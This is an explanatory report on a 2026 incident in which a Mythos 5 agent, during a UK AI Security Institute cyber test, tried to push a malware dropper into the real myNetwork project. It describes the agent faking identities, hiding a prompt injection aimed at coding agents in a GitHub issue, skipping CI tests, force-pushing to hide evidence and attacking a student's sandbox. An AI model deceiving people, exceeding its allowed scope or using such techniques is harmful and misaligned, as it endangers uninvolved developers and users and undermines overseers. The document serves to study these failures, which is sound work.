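# How Student Sinan Can Demir Exposed the Mythos 5 Pull Request to the myNetwork Project

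## What was the UK AI Security Institute testing when the incident happened?

In late July 2026 an AI agent tried to plant malware in myNetwork, a network-scanning program whose code is publicly available on GitHub. An agent is an AI model that works on a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a command line and a web connection. The agent ran on Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking skills at the time. myNetwork had no connection to the test. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and posted a public warning. The agent denied this, then created a second account in the name of an engineer in Germany to contradict him. The developer in charge of myNetwork sided with Demir and rejected the code. AISI disclosed the incident on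 4 August without naming Demir or the project, and Reuters (2026) identified both on 20 August.

### How an open-source project takes in outside code

Open-source software has code that anyone may read and copy. Much of it is on GitHub, where each project has a repository that stores its code and history. A maintainer decides what goes into the project, and on a small project the maintainer is often a single volunteer.

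An outsider normally cannot edit the repository directly. They usually copy it, change the copy and open a pull request, which is a public proposal to bring those changes into the original. GitHub shows the lines that the proposal would add or remove and lets other users comment. The maintainer reviews the change, perhaps runs it, and then either merges it, which makes it part of the project, or closes it. Merged code generally reaches users when the maintainer publishes the next release and they install it, either themselves or through automatic updates. Users can also open an issue, which is a public bug report or request that doesn't include a proposed change.

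GitHub does not make contributors prove who they are. A maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger has to judge it by the code, the stranger's past activity, and other users' comments in the thread. In *UK Cyber Test*, an analysis for the security company Socket, Gooding pointed out that an agent can fake both the activity and the comments. One way is to use a sock puppet, an account that poses as an independent person but belongs to someone already in the discussion.

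The malware in this case was a dropper, a small piece of code that installs other, harmful code on the machine that runs it. A dropper suits a pull request well because it can be a few lines long and the harmful code can stay on another server until the dropper fetches it. A reviewer who reads every line of the pull request may therefore never see the harmful code.

Slipping a dropper into a project is a form of supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that victims will later install or update. Reuters cited as examples the NotPetya attack that paralysed Ukrainian institutions in 2017 and the SolarWinds campaign that let Russian spies into US government networks in 2020. These cases show how far such attacks can spread, but they are a poor guide to what was at stake with myNetwork because Reuters did not say how many people use it.

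### AISI and Mythos 5

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Dunton noted in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). It tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, ideally before public release, and their developers give it access that ordinary customers do not get.

Mythos 5 is an obvious candidate for that kind of scrutiny. When Anthropic launched it in June 2026, the company said it had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. On the same day, Anthropic launched Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. The relevant safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When they detect one about hacking, a weaker Anthropic model answers in Fable 5's place. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards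 lifted, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that the company suspended access to Mythos 5, restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls, and has since released two newer versions.

Before launch, Anthropic had also run an automated assessment for misbehaviour such as deception. It found a low level in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. This result is probably relevant to AISI's instructions to the agents, which did not tell them to avoid deceiving people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the blog post of 4 August, explains that the institute left this out because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developers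 intend) needed telling.

### The test

The exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard format in security training in which the agent has to break into a network and retrieve protected data, the "flag". The network was a cyber range, a simulated network on which testers measure hacking skill. AISI wanted to compare its existing range with a new one. Both were versions of a scenario called "Doing Life", and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) described the second version, DL-v2, as harder.

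AISI tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. In each run, an agent started inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with a large set of hacking tools. The agent could run commands and write its own code without a human approving the steps. The run that reached myNetwork lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding.

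Two permissions shaped everything that followed. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

AISI turned the classifiers off because it wanted to know what the models could do in the hands of someone trying to misuse them. With the classifiers on, an attack might fail because the model lacked the skill or only because a filter blocked it, and testers would learn little about what happens once someone gets around the filter. Turning the classifiers off does not retrain the model, so whatever Mythos 5 had learned about honesty was still there during the test.

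AISI gave two reasons for allowing internet access. A capable human attacker has it, so a realistic test should include it, and the agents needed to download tools. The first reason supports broad access. The second is weaker, because the agents could have downloaded the tools through a connection limited to a short list of approved sites. AISI already used finer network controls in all its evaluations except cyber testing. It conceded that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

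AISI also admitted that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, a point highlighted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI had no monitoring that could block an action as it happened. Its staff learned of the trouble on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. In some runs, the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended way into the network.

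The programmer Simon Willison was most surprised that the agents had an open internet connection. Given that connection and the missing classifiers, Willison (2026) called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". That seems right about how the agents could reach GitHub. It is less convincing about why Mythos 5 invented people there to vouch for its code, since an agent can have a web connection and a hard task without doing that. AISI had expected the agents to use the internet to fetch tools, and wrote that the behaviour went to "an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

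AISI stressed, correctly, that its test conditions do not reflect how the public gets these models. But the gap is narrower for Mythos 5 than the statement may suggest, because Anthropic's launch terms gave Glasswing partners the model with its cyber safeguards lifted. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) made the same observation. AISI's version differed from the partners' at least partly in the task and the setting around the model.

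The agents reached GitHub over a connection that AISI had opened on purpose. None of them broke out of AISI's sandbox, the isolated environment that kept them away from the institute's other systems, and AISI found no sign that any tried. By contrast, in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that summer, agents running OpenAI's models exploited weaknesses in their sandbox, as SC Media noted. In a test by the security firm Irregular on 29 July, a configuration error let OpenAI's models onto the public internet, where they broke into a real site they mistook for part of the exercise, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*.

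### What AISI counted

After stopping the test, AISI reviewed all 122 runs for "unsanctioned actions", meaning distinct things an agent did beyond the scope of the test. It found them with two models, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not name the other five models. The figure of nine affected Mythos 5 runs comes from Anthropic's later analysis, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026).

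| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI wrote that the 19 cases in the last column were "not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, the one that went after myNetwork. AISI's 35-page technical report, published with the blog post, splits that activity into steps. A reader's summary under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) gives an idea of how small those steps are. Its numbering for what appears to be the myNetwork run goes up to 1-7, with setting up an email service as entry 1-6 and spear-phishing (sending deceptive messages to chosen individuals) as entry 1-7.

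The other entries vary widely in seriousness. In four Mythos 5 runs, iTnews reported, the agent exposed its own attack tools through public tunnelling services, which make a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. In another, much more serious run, according to Gooding, the agent put malicious code into repositories that a GitHub service scans automatically, and the code then ran inside at least 53 of GitHub's own containers (small isolated environments for running software). AISI found no evidence that it got any further into GitHub's systems.

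GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions happened in a single run. Its agent registered accounts with six providers of tunnelling and internet-address services and got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. It then put a malicious server online, built to exploit a known flaw in the range's target machine. The attack failed because the server listened on a non-standard port, where no real system would have contacted it.

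The totals of 17 and 2 are a bad way to compare the models because they depend on how finely AISI divided one very long run, and because Mythos 5 had eight more runs. It is better to compare the share of runs affected, which was 9 of 43 (about 21 per cent) for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (about 3 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs had been independent and equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, with Mythos 5 higher, a little under 2 per cent of the time, which would be decent evidence of a real difference.

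The runs were not independent, however. One Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub credentials in a public place, where agents in other runs found them and took over the account. Agents also used a shared repository as a message board to leave each other instructions. One agent's misconduct could therefore make the next agent's easier. This also happened between different companies' models. CyberScoop reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused GitHub credentials that another agent had left behind. An earlier agent may have contributed to the one bad run in the table for OpenAI.

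The runs also may not have been equally hard. The two ranges differed in difficulty, and the faulty instructions affected only some runs, including the two most serious by Mythos 5, according to Gooding. Unless both models received those instructions equally often, AISI's mistake explains some of the gap between the models.

None of this clears Mythos 5. In the published accounts, GPT-5.6 Sol's actions involved servers, sign-up checks and leftover credentials, while Mythos 5 made a sustained effort to manipulate a human maintainer. This difference in kind rests almost entirely on what one agent did in one run.

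## Why did the agent attack myNetwork, and what did its pull request contain?

The agent attacked myNetwork because it had wrongly concluded that a machine inside AISI's simulated network would download and install the program. Malware in myNetwork would then give the agent a way in. According to AISI, the agent was trying to finish its task. The Record reported that the agent decided on a supply-chain attack by itself.

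### The entrance that the instructions put off limits

On DL-v1, one of AISI's two ranges, the agent starts inside the target network, as Pignati (2026) explained in *Not an Isolated Case*. On DL-v2, the other range, it starts outside and has to break in first. The run that reached myNetwork took place on DL-v2, but AISI had mistakenly given agents on that range the instructions written for DL-v1, according to SC Media. Those instructions prohibited attacking the machine that a DL-v2 agent is supposed to enter through. The rule was presumably harmless on DL-v1, where the agent is already past that point, but it left DL-v2 agents with no permitted way to solve the challenge.

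An agent in that position could keep probing the rest of the range, give up, or look for a way in somewhere else. Pignati noted that with correct instructions it would not have needed to look elsewhere, because both ranges could be solved without the internet.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that AISI researchers ran afterwards, which give some evidence of how the agent got from a blocked entrance to GitHub. The researchers took a saved summary of the run from the point where the agent was about to submit malicious code. They then either asked Mythos 5 questions about its situation or let it continue with simulated responses in place of the internet. In some of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that every other route looked blocked, that a challenge must have a solution, and that the GitHub route must therefore be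 the intended one. The researchers classed this reasoning as circular because Mythos 5 had to assume that the GitHub route was part of the exercise to conclude that it was.

They are right, though the middle step is normally a fair assumption, because people who design these challenges leave a way to solve them. AISI had accidentally set one that couldn't be solved within the rules, and an agent that trusted the designers would have been more inclined to see a solution where there was none.

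It is unclear how much this mistake contributed to the attack. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it also found that agents in some runs broke rules even with all the instructions they needed. The faulty instructions could still have been necessary for the attack on myNetwork, since both of the most serious Mythos 5 runs had them and some of the misconduct elsewhere was much milder.

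In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a target that the model had permission to attack. Each challenge began with a summary of attempts that had already failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60 per cent of its attempts at these challenges, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Being stuck was therefore often enough to lead Mythos 5 to try such an attack. The rates on the real internet could differ, but these results suggest that AISI's mistake made an attack more likely without being the main reason for it.

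### From a DNS record to a stranger's project

The agent's path to myNetwork began with DNS, the system that translates names such as github.com into the numerical addresses computers use. A DNS server keeps its recent answers in a cache, and someone who can query the cache can often work out which names other machines have looked up. The agent did this in the range. According to Mythos 5's later description, something was looking up GitHub's address for automated requests every minute or two. The cache also held the name of an email provider.

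The agent inferred from the GitHub lookups that an automated process in the range was monitoring GitHub. This was a reasonable guess, because many programs check GitHub for updates. But a DNS record shows only the name of a site, not which of the site's projects a machine is checking or what the machine does with anything it downloads.

The agent found the project by searching GitHub for words connected with the range's fictional setting. A repository name matched one of these words, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent took the match as a sign that it was on the right track.

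The match provided almost no evidence. GitHub holds so many repositories that a search for nearly any common word will return some, and the agent was looking at this one only because it contained the word. As Järviniemi and colleagues pointed out, the search itself explains the resemblance. The match might have counted as evidence if the agent had found the project some other way and then noticed that it fitted the theme.

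Next, the agent found that the domain of a developer's email address (the part after the @) matched an entry in the DNS cache. It concluded that this developer, whom it went on to target, had some presence inside the range. However, the domain belonged to a mail provider, so anyone else with an account there would also have matched. The cache was also shared, so the lookups could have come from a machine outside the range.

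The lookups seem to have influenced the model more than the name did. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was a real person, the lookups were one of the most common reasons it gave for thinking the maintainer was part of the exercise. It cited them in 86 per cent of answers, and the name's match with the range's theme in 21 per cent. Those answers come from the replays, so they are only indirect evidence of why the model made its original choice.

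The mistake was probably persuasive because two weak clues seemed to confirm each other. A project fitted the theme, and a developer's email provider was in the cache. The agent was bound to find a project that fitted the theme because it was searching for one, and many developers use a popular email provider.

### Two developers, at least three repositories

Published accounts differ on whom the agent targeted. Gooding described two developers and one repository. The Hacker News described two developers with their own repositories. In its account, the keyword led the agent to the first developer, and from there it reached the second, whose email domain was in the cache. SC Media attributed myNetwork and a second project, myPhotos, to one developer and mentioned emails to "another developer". The Record described a single project with more than one maintainer.

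Most of this is consistent if the two developers had separate projects and the second one owned both myNetwork and myPhotos. Järviniemi and colleagues' paper supports that reading. They placed Opus 5, another Anthropic model, in the same situation, and the paper quotes reasoning in which it distinguishes the maintainer's two apps from a third party's repositories. On this reading, Gooding's one repository is the one that received the pull request. Only The Record's description conflicts with it, perhaps because AISI's diagram of the attack refers to "both maintainers" without saying that they maintained different projects.

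Sources differ on how the agent found myNetwork. The Hacker News reported that it reached the project through the first developer, while Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that it found the maintainer's account and repository by searching for theme words. Both accounts could be true if the agent searched more than once.

### The plan

The agent's plan depended on four things happening in order:

1. The maintainer merges the pull request into myNetwork.
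2. The project publishes a release that contains the malware.
3. A machine in the range installs the release through an automatic update.
4. The malware gives the agent control of that machine, and so a way into the simulated network.

The Hacker News judged the agent's reasoning "wrong at every link", which is true of it as a way to reach the flag. But the errors were of different kinds, which matters for how dangerous the plan was.

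The first step depended on a maintainer who was a stranger to the agent. The agent had noticed that this maintainer opened and merged pull requests within about a minute, and in the replays Mythos 5 treated this as a sign of automation set up by the test's designers. Järviniemi and colleagues answered that a person working with AI coding tools would leave the same pattern. The pattern was also a poor guide to what would happen to the agent's own pull request, because developers who merge their own changes with little review may check a stranger's code much more carefully.

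In the second link, the agent was right that myNetwork had a release process that turned merged code into installers, but wrong about who would receive them. The installers would have gone to members of the public who wanted a network scanner.

The third link had hardly any support. No machine in the range was waiting for a new version of myNetwork. In the replays, Mythos 5 cited the GitHub lookups and the project's download figures, which were low and nearly the same from one release to the next. It took these figures as a sign of an automated set-up. Järviniemi and colleagues considered them negligible evidence that range machines were downloading the project. A small project with a few regular users could easily produce similar numbers.

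The fourth link failed along with the third. The malware might well have given the agent control of some computers, but those computers would have belonged to people outside the test and would not have held the flag.

So the plan could not have worked even if everyone had done what the agent hoped. Only the first two steps could have worked, and they were the ones that would have harmed real people.

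### The pull request

Before it approached the maintainer, the agent gathered public information about both developers and confirmed that one of their email addresses was active. It also used the times of past code changes to estimate when its target would be online, The Hacker News reported.

It then opened the pull request from an account called miraholt31. AISI's diagram shows the title as "Fix crash by adding fallback", with a comment from the agent that it had reviewed the change itself and thought it was ready to merge. The request did contain a working bug fix. Hidden in the same set of changes was the dropper. (After other people objected to the code, the agent replaced the dropper twice.)

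The bug fix worked, so a maintainer who tested the change would have found that it did what the title described. The fix also gave the maintainer a reason to want the code and made its author look competent. A volunteer with little time may reasonably consider both when deciding how closely to read a stranger's work, but in this case neither showed whether the code was safe.

Merging the pull request would have put two groups at risk. Anyone developing myNetwork, including the maintainer, would have received the dropper with the latest code. So would anyone who later downloaded an installer, because the release process would have built the dropper into it. The second group would have been less likely to notice, because they would have been installing a finished program from the project's own page without seeing a list of changed lines.

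The second group was probably small. Järviniemi and colleagues quote an answer in which Mythos 5 gives download counts of two and three per release for the project's files. Even if some people obtained the code in ways these counts miss, the attack was far smaller in scale than SolarWinds. It could still have been serious for the people affected, especially developers, whose computers often hold passwords or access keys for other projects.

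### Other attempts on the same developer

Besides submitting the pull request, the agent targeted the maintainer through AI coding tools, email and a false status message.

The maintainer's GitHub profile mentioned AI coding tools, and the repository contained a CLAUDE.md file, which developers use to give standing instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacking agent tried to exploit this by posting an issue on myPhotos that hid a prompt injection, which is text planted to make an AI system that reads it follow the attacker's instructions. AISI's diagram shows the issue as a bug report about an app that crashes on startup, with a supposed step for reproducing the crash.

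Gooding explained that a person reading the issue on GitHub's website would not have seen the hidden text, but a coding agent that fetched the issue directly would have. It contained instructions, addressed to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, to download and run a script. According to SC Media, the intended target was the maintainer's Claude Code. If the maintainer had asked it to look into the bug and it had followed the hidden instructions, the script would have run without anyone merging anything.

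This attempt made sense only because the same person maintained both myPhotos and myNetwork. myPhotos had no more connection to the range than myNetwork did, but a program running on the maintainer's computer might have given the agent access to either project. It is far from certain that Claude Code would have followed the instructions, since developers train such tools to resist injected text and the tools often ask the user before running a command.

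The agent also left a false status message for the next AI agent, made to look like a bot's output. In it, the agent claimed that the pull request had been approved and only needed to be merged. A coding assistant that relied on the message might have merged the pull request or advised the maintainer to merge it.

The agent also contacted both developers directly under invented names, using an online file-transfer service that lets people send files to strangers. Gooding counted five transfers. The agent sent malicious files in two of them and used the other three to press for the pull request to be merged and released. SC Media reported that the agent hoped to infect the recipients' systems and obtain GitHub credentials that it could have used to merge the code itself. AISI could not establish whether either developer opened the messages.

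The accounts differ slightly on the number of messages. AISI's diagram lists emails "plus five file transfers", while Pignati counted five emails in total. File-transfer services usually notify the recipient by email, so some or all of these may be the same messages counted differently.

The credential theft was probably the most dangerous of these attempts. The pull request and the three persuasive messages could succeed only if the maintainer agreed to the change. With the maintainer's credentials, the agent could have sent users the malware without anyone's agreement, in a release that appeared to come from the person they trusted.

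### The order of events

The agent's whole run lasted 34.5 hours, and part of that must have gone on the range itself, the search for a target and the research on the two developers. The Hacker News wrote that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get its malware merged, but that figure appears to cover roughly the whole run.

AISI's diagram divides the run into three stages. In the first, the agent chose its target and opened the pull request. In the second, it added the prompt injection, the emails, the file transfers and the false status message. In the third, after Demir's public warning, it tried to hide what it had done and make others doubt the accusation.

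The stages may have been less separate than they look in the diagram. In one of the replays, Mythos 5 described the prompt injection as part of its remaining plan and called the pull request the "fallback". Since the researchers had saved the run just before the agent submitted malicious code, the issue on myPhotos may already have been up when the pull request opened. If so, the agent tried to trick the maintainer's software before turning to the maintainer.

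The run probably began late on 26 July. This agent's attempts to reach GitHub caused the traffic that alerted AISI on the morning of 28 July, and AISI ended every run within an hour. Counting back 34.5 hours from that morning gives the night of the 26th, if the agent was still working when AISI stopped it. It probably was. According to Pignati, an agent in these tests continued until it solved the challenge or used up its budget, and this one had no permitted way to solve it.

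## How did Demir find the malware and check that he was right?

Demir came across the malware while looking for open-source projects to contribute to. His account comes mainly from his interview with Reuters and from AISI's technical report, where he appears as PERSON_C. Reuters checked his account against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time. These records can confirm what people wrote to each other, but they are less help with why Demir was on GitHub or what he was thinking, so those parts rest on his word.

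### Why he was looking at myNetwork

Demir told Reuters that he had missed out on more than 20 internships over the summer. He turned to GitHub to build a portfolio, because some people in the technology industry treat a programmer's activity there as a guide to how productive they would be at work. He noticed a set of projects that looked like they could use help, including myNetwork.

Someone in that position has a reason to read a project's open pull requests, to see what other people are already working on. There may have been very few. In AISI's diagram of the attack, the agent's false status message refers to "PR #3", and GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence. If AISI kept the real number, only two issues or pull requests came before it.

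### Reading the changed lines

Demir wrote on the project's page that the pull request from miraholt31 "contains a hidden malware dropper". This is one of the best-supported details in the story, because Reuters quoted the message from the archived exchange, and AISI's diagram, which Willison described in full, shows PERSON_C warning that the code contains malware and should not be merged. But the summary in AISI's blog post credits a human maintainer with catching the code and doesn't mention the stranger who pointed it out.

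It is less clear what first made Demir suspicious. The Hacker News credited a human who "read the diff", the list of changed lines. Reuters did not say which lines caught Demir's attention.

A careful reader could have found at least two clues. One was the dropper itself, since a fix for a crash rarely needs to install another program. The other was a check that the agent had put around the dropper. According to The Hacker News, the code skipped the dropper if it found signs that it was running in continuous integration, the automated tests that many projects run on each proposed change. Hiding an installation from those tests is hard to justify, though programs sometimes have ordinary reasons to behave differently during tests.

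The check was there to defeat automated testing. The tests could have run the bug fix, which worked, without triggering the dropper, and the maintainer would have seen a clean result. A person reading the code could still see the dropper, because it was there whether or not it ran.

Reading the code works only if the reader understands it, and attackers often disguise the lines that matter. A reader may see that a dropper will run an unknown program without learning what that program does. Nor does the code show why someone put it there. Developers do leave test code in by accident, and miraholt31 later offered that excuse. A reading also covers only one version of the code, so when the agent later replaced the dropper, anyone who had found the first one had to look again.

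Most of these limits mattered little for the maintainer's decision. A maintainer can refuse to send users an unknown program without knowing what it does or whether its author meant harm. The limits mattered more to Demir, because he had publicly accused someone of hiding malware.

### Running the code in a sandbox

Demir also ran suspicious code in a sandbox of his own. The Reuters story does not mention this, but AISI wrote that a member of the public who suspected the code had opened it in an isolated environment built to contain such code. SC Media, drawing on both Reuters and the technical report, identified that person as Demir.

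Running code in a sandbox can show what reading it leaves uncertain, because a tester can watch which files the program changes, which servers it contacts and which other programs it starts. If a supposed crash fix gives an outsider control of the machine, its author can no longer plausibly call it harmless. A run in which nothing happens is much weaker evidence, because malware can stay inactive when it detects a test, as this dropper was meant to do in continuous integration, or wait for a later date or a command.

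According to AISI's diagram, the agent "briefly had access to their sandbox" during the test. "Their sandbox" means Demir's, which was separate from the AISI sandbox where the agent was running. The diagram does not show how the agent got in or what it did there. The malware may have opened a connection from Demir's sandbox back to the agent and waited for commands, as malware commonly does. If so, an agent in a British government test could briefly run commands in an environment belonging to a student who had no part in the test.

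On Demir's everyday computer, the same access could have exposed his files, saved passwords and GitHub login. With the login, the agent could have withdrawn the warning under Demir's name, which would probably have been more persuasive than anything an invented user could write.

The sandbox limited the agent to whatever was inside it. The protection this gave depended on how Demir had set it up. A sandbox that holds real passwords or shares folders with the main computer still exposes them, and some malware can exploit flaws in the sandbox to escape. His sandbox must have had some outside connection, or the agent could not have reached it. Cutting that connection would have been safer, but the malware might then have failed to contact its server and looked harmless.

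AISI said some of the agents' actions had a limited real-world effect "but in contained circumstances", and it found no resulting harm when it investigated. The access to Demir's sandbox fits that description, although AISI did not specify in the blog post which actions it meant.

It is unclear which code Demir ran. SC Media wrote as if it was the code in the pull request. In AISI's diagram, the test appears directly below the prompt injection on myPhotos, and "this malicious code" could refer to the script that the injection instructed coding agents to run. If he ran that script, the result proved that the myPhotos issue was an attack but was only indirect evidence about the pull request.

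It is also uncertain when Demir ran the code. SC Media placed the run after the agent's replies had made him doubt himself, while AISI's diagram puts it in the second stage of the attack, before his public warning in the third. Neither source settles the order, because the diagram groups events partly by type and SC Media seems to have combined Demir's account of his doubts with AISI's account of the test. Unless Demir ran the code before he accused miraholt31, the accusation probably rested only on reading it, not on seeing it act.

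### The second trap

SC Media reported that Demir also found the prompt injection on myPhotos while investigating the pull request. The ordinary web page did not show it, so he must have looked at the issue's underlying text or used a tool that read it. SC Media did not say which, and the Reuters story does not mention the issue.

This discovery could strengthen his case. Stray code in one proposal might be an accident, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason for hiding instructions in a bug report so that software will download and run a script. The same person maintained both projects, which suggested that someone was targeting that person. This did not prove that miraholt31 was responsible for both the pull request and the bug report, unless they came from the same account.

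### Doubt, and a question to Claude

The agent replied to Demir's warning from two accounts, insisting on both that the code was safe. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". The archived messages do contain detailed rebuttals. His doubt was reasonable, since he had no position in the project and had come to GitHub to impress employers, who might see a false accusation there.

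He then asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about the code. According to Reuters, the answer confirmed his suspicions and he held firm. The evidence that he used Claude seems to be his own account, and Reuters did not report which version he used or how he worded the question.

A chatbot can notice things in code that the first reader missed. It can also explain an unfamiliar line to someone who fears having misread it, which may have been more useful to Demir at that point. But a chatbot that receives code as text is only reading it, as he had done. It cannot examine a program that the dropper has yet to fetch or establish what the author intended.

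It can also give bad reasons with confidence. Järviniemi and colleagues asked AI models whether myNetwork's maintainer was a real person, and all the models they compared sometimes supported the wrong answer with irrelevant reasons. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the CLAUDE.md file as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although human developers who use Claude often have such a file. Demir's question was probably easier to check, because if Claude pointed to a line that downloaded and ran something, he could read the line himself.

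Mythos 5 is also a Claude model, so Demir was asking one Anthropic model to judge another's work. The two may have shared some weaknesses, and a human colleague or another company's model would have been a more independent reader. However, the agent was trying to get the code merged to finish its task, while the chatbot had no such task. This difference can matter even within a single model. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often continued the attack even though, when asked directly about the same situation, it answered that the attack would harm a real person. That is some reason to trust an answer to a direct question more than the assurances of an agent at work, though it isn't evidence of how well Claude reviews code.

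The kind of AI tool Demir used also mattered, because a chatbot that only reads pasted text cannot start a program on the user's computer. If he had instead asked a coding agent to look into the myPhotos issue, it might have run the hidden script outside his sandbox.

Throughout the exchange, Demir believed he was dealing with a person. He told Reuters that he thought so "because it was clearly lying to me", and that he had not imagined an AI could lie to real developers. His mistake did not affect his checks on the code, because a dropper does the same thing whoever wrote it. It might have affected how much weight he gave the second account, since agreement between two accounts is useful evidence only if they belong to different people who have each read the code. But a human attacker could also have used two accounts, and Reuters did not say whether Demir suspected this.

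### The maintainer's refusal

Digital Health Insights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026) reported that the pull request was still open when the agent stopped, and that the agent stopped only when it reached its token limit, a cap on how much text it could process. If that is right, AISI's shutdown on 28 July did not end this run, and the run may have begun somewhat earlier than the night of the 26th. The maintainer could also still have merged the code after the run ended.

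The maintainer eventually sided with Demir and closed the pull request, writing that they had rejected it "for security reasons". Reuters quoted those words, and AISI separately reported the refusal. SC Media reported that the maintainer had confirmed there was a malicious dropper. Reuters could not reach the maintainer for comment. None of these accounts says whether the maintainer tested the code or relied on Demir's findings.

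## How did the agent try to discredit Demir's warning?

Demir's warning gave the maintainer, the only person who could merge the code, a reason not to. The agent responded by denying the accusation, rewriting the code that Demir had complained about, and inventing a myNetwork user who took its side.

The order of these moves is only partly clear. The Hacker News put the denial first, then the rewriting, then the comment from the second account. AISI's diagram of the attack, as Willison described it, also puts the denial before the second account's comment but leaves out the rewriting.

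The agent's exact wording is also a little uncertain. Demir's warning reads differently in the archived exchange that Reuters saw and in AISI's diagram. Either Demir posted more than one warning or AISI shortened his words, and if it did, it may have shortened the agent's too.

### The denial

According to the diagram, the agent replied from the miraholt31 account, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." This was a bold claim, because the changed lines were public and anyone who could read the code could check it. But a specific denial can also make people less likely to check. A maintainer who sees a stranger say "malware" and the author answer with a technical explanation may feel that someone has already examined the question.

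The agent also claimed that the suspect code was left over from private testing. This excuse contradicts its flat denial if both were about the same version of the code, because the agent would have had no reason to excuse code that did nothing. The two statements fit together better if the agent made the excuse about one version, replaced that version, and then issued the denial about the next.

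The excuse was weak in any case. Leftover test code would normally run during tests and do nothing for users, but the dropper skipped automated tests and ran for users.

Another line from the exchange, "I don't think your warning is fair", became the best known after Constantin's article quoted it in October. According to the article's summary, Mythos 5 said this to "a real GitHub maintainer", but it was more probably replying to Demir. "Your warning" implies that the person addressed had given one, and both Reuters and AISI's diagram attribute the public warning to Demir. The only public statement they report from the maintainer is the refusal at the end. However, the maintainer may have repeated Demir's warning by then, and the agent may have been answering the maintainer.

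The maintainer and Demir could both read what the agent wrote, whichever of them it addressed. When AISI (2026) returned to the incident in October, it described the fake accounts as a way to pressure the maintainer. The line about fairness could influence both readers. It presented a contributor to the maintainer as badly treated, and it shifted the argument with Demir from what the code did to how he had behaved. Demir was sensitive to this because he was already worried that he had wrongly accused someone.

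### The rewritten history

Git, the software that GitHub is built on, stores a project's history as a series of saved sets of changes called commits. A pull request points to a branch, a separate line of commits that the contributor controls. To correct something, a contributor normally adds another commit, and the earlier ones stay visible. A force-push instead replaces the old commits with new ones, and the pull request then shows the new version as if it had been there from the start.

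The Hacker News reported that, after the warning, the agent did this to erase the evidence. AISI was probably describing the same step when it wrote that the agent "edited its earlier activity to appear harmless".

Contributors often force-push to tidy up their commits before a merge, and some maintainers ask them to, so a force-push is not suspicious in itself. But someone accused of hiding malware can also use one to remove the code that the accusation describes. Anyone who later reads Demir's warning and opens the list of changed lines won't find what he described, which makes him look careless or even dishonest.

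Force-pushing is a poor way to destroy evidence, though. GitHub notes it in the pull request's timeline, usually with a link for comparing the old and new versions. Anyone who copied the old code still has it, and GitHub has already emailed the comments to people following the project. The maintainer could therefore have found out that the code had changed after Demir's warning, but only by checking the timeline as well as the current code.

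The agent also still needed the malware. Removing the dropper would have made its denials true, but then it would have gained nothing from a merge. According to The Hacker News, the agent went through three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after someone on the thread caught it. So it kept trying to write code that would look clean to a reader who had been warned but would still give it control of the machine.

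The warning is more impressive than a single comment would suggest, because someone had to read the new code after the agent had said the problem was gone. The accounts do not make clear whether Demir did this every time. The replacements also counted against the agent, because a contributor with nothing to hide has little reason to keep rewriting the code that people are objecting to.

AISI also reported that the agent considered continuing under a new identity. A new account could have opened another pull request with no warning on it, and Demir would have had to notice that one too. AISI did not report that the agent actually switched identities.

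### Lena Brandt

The second account belonged to "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany. According to The Hacker News, the agent presented Brandt as a user of the software. Brandt therefore appeared to have the skill to judge the pull request and a personal reason to judge it honestly, since a user would want the crash fixed but would be among the first victims if the fix contained malware.

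In the diagram, Brandt claims to have reviewed the code and found no "download or malware in the diff". The diff shows only the current version of the changed lines. If the agent had force-pushed by then, Brandt was vouching for different code than Demir had warned about, and a reader who missed the change would have thought they were disagreeing about the same lines.

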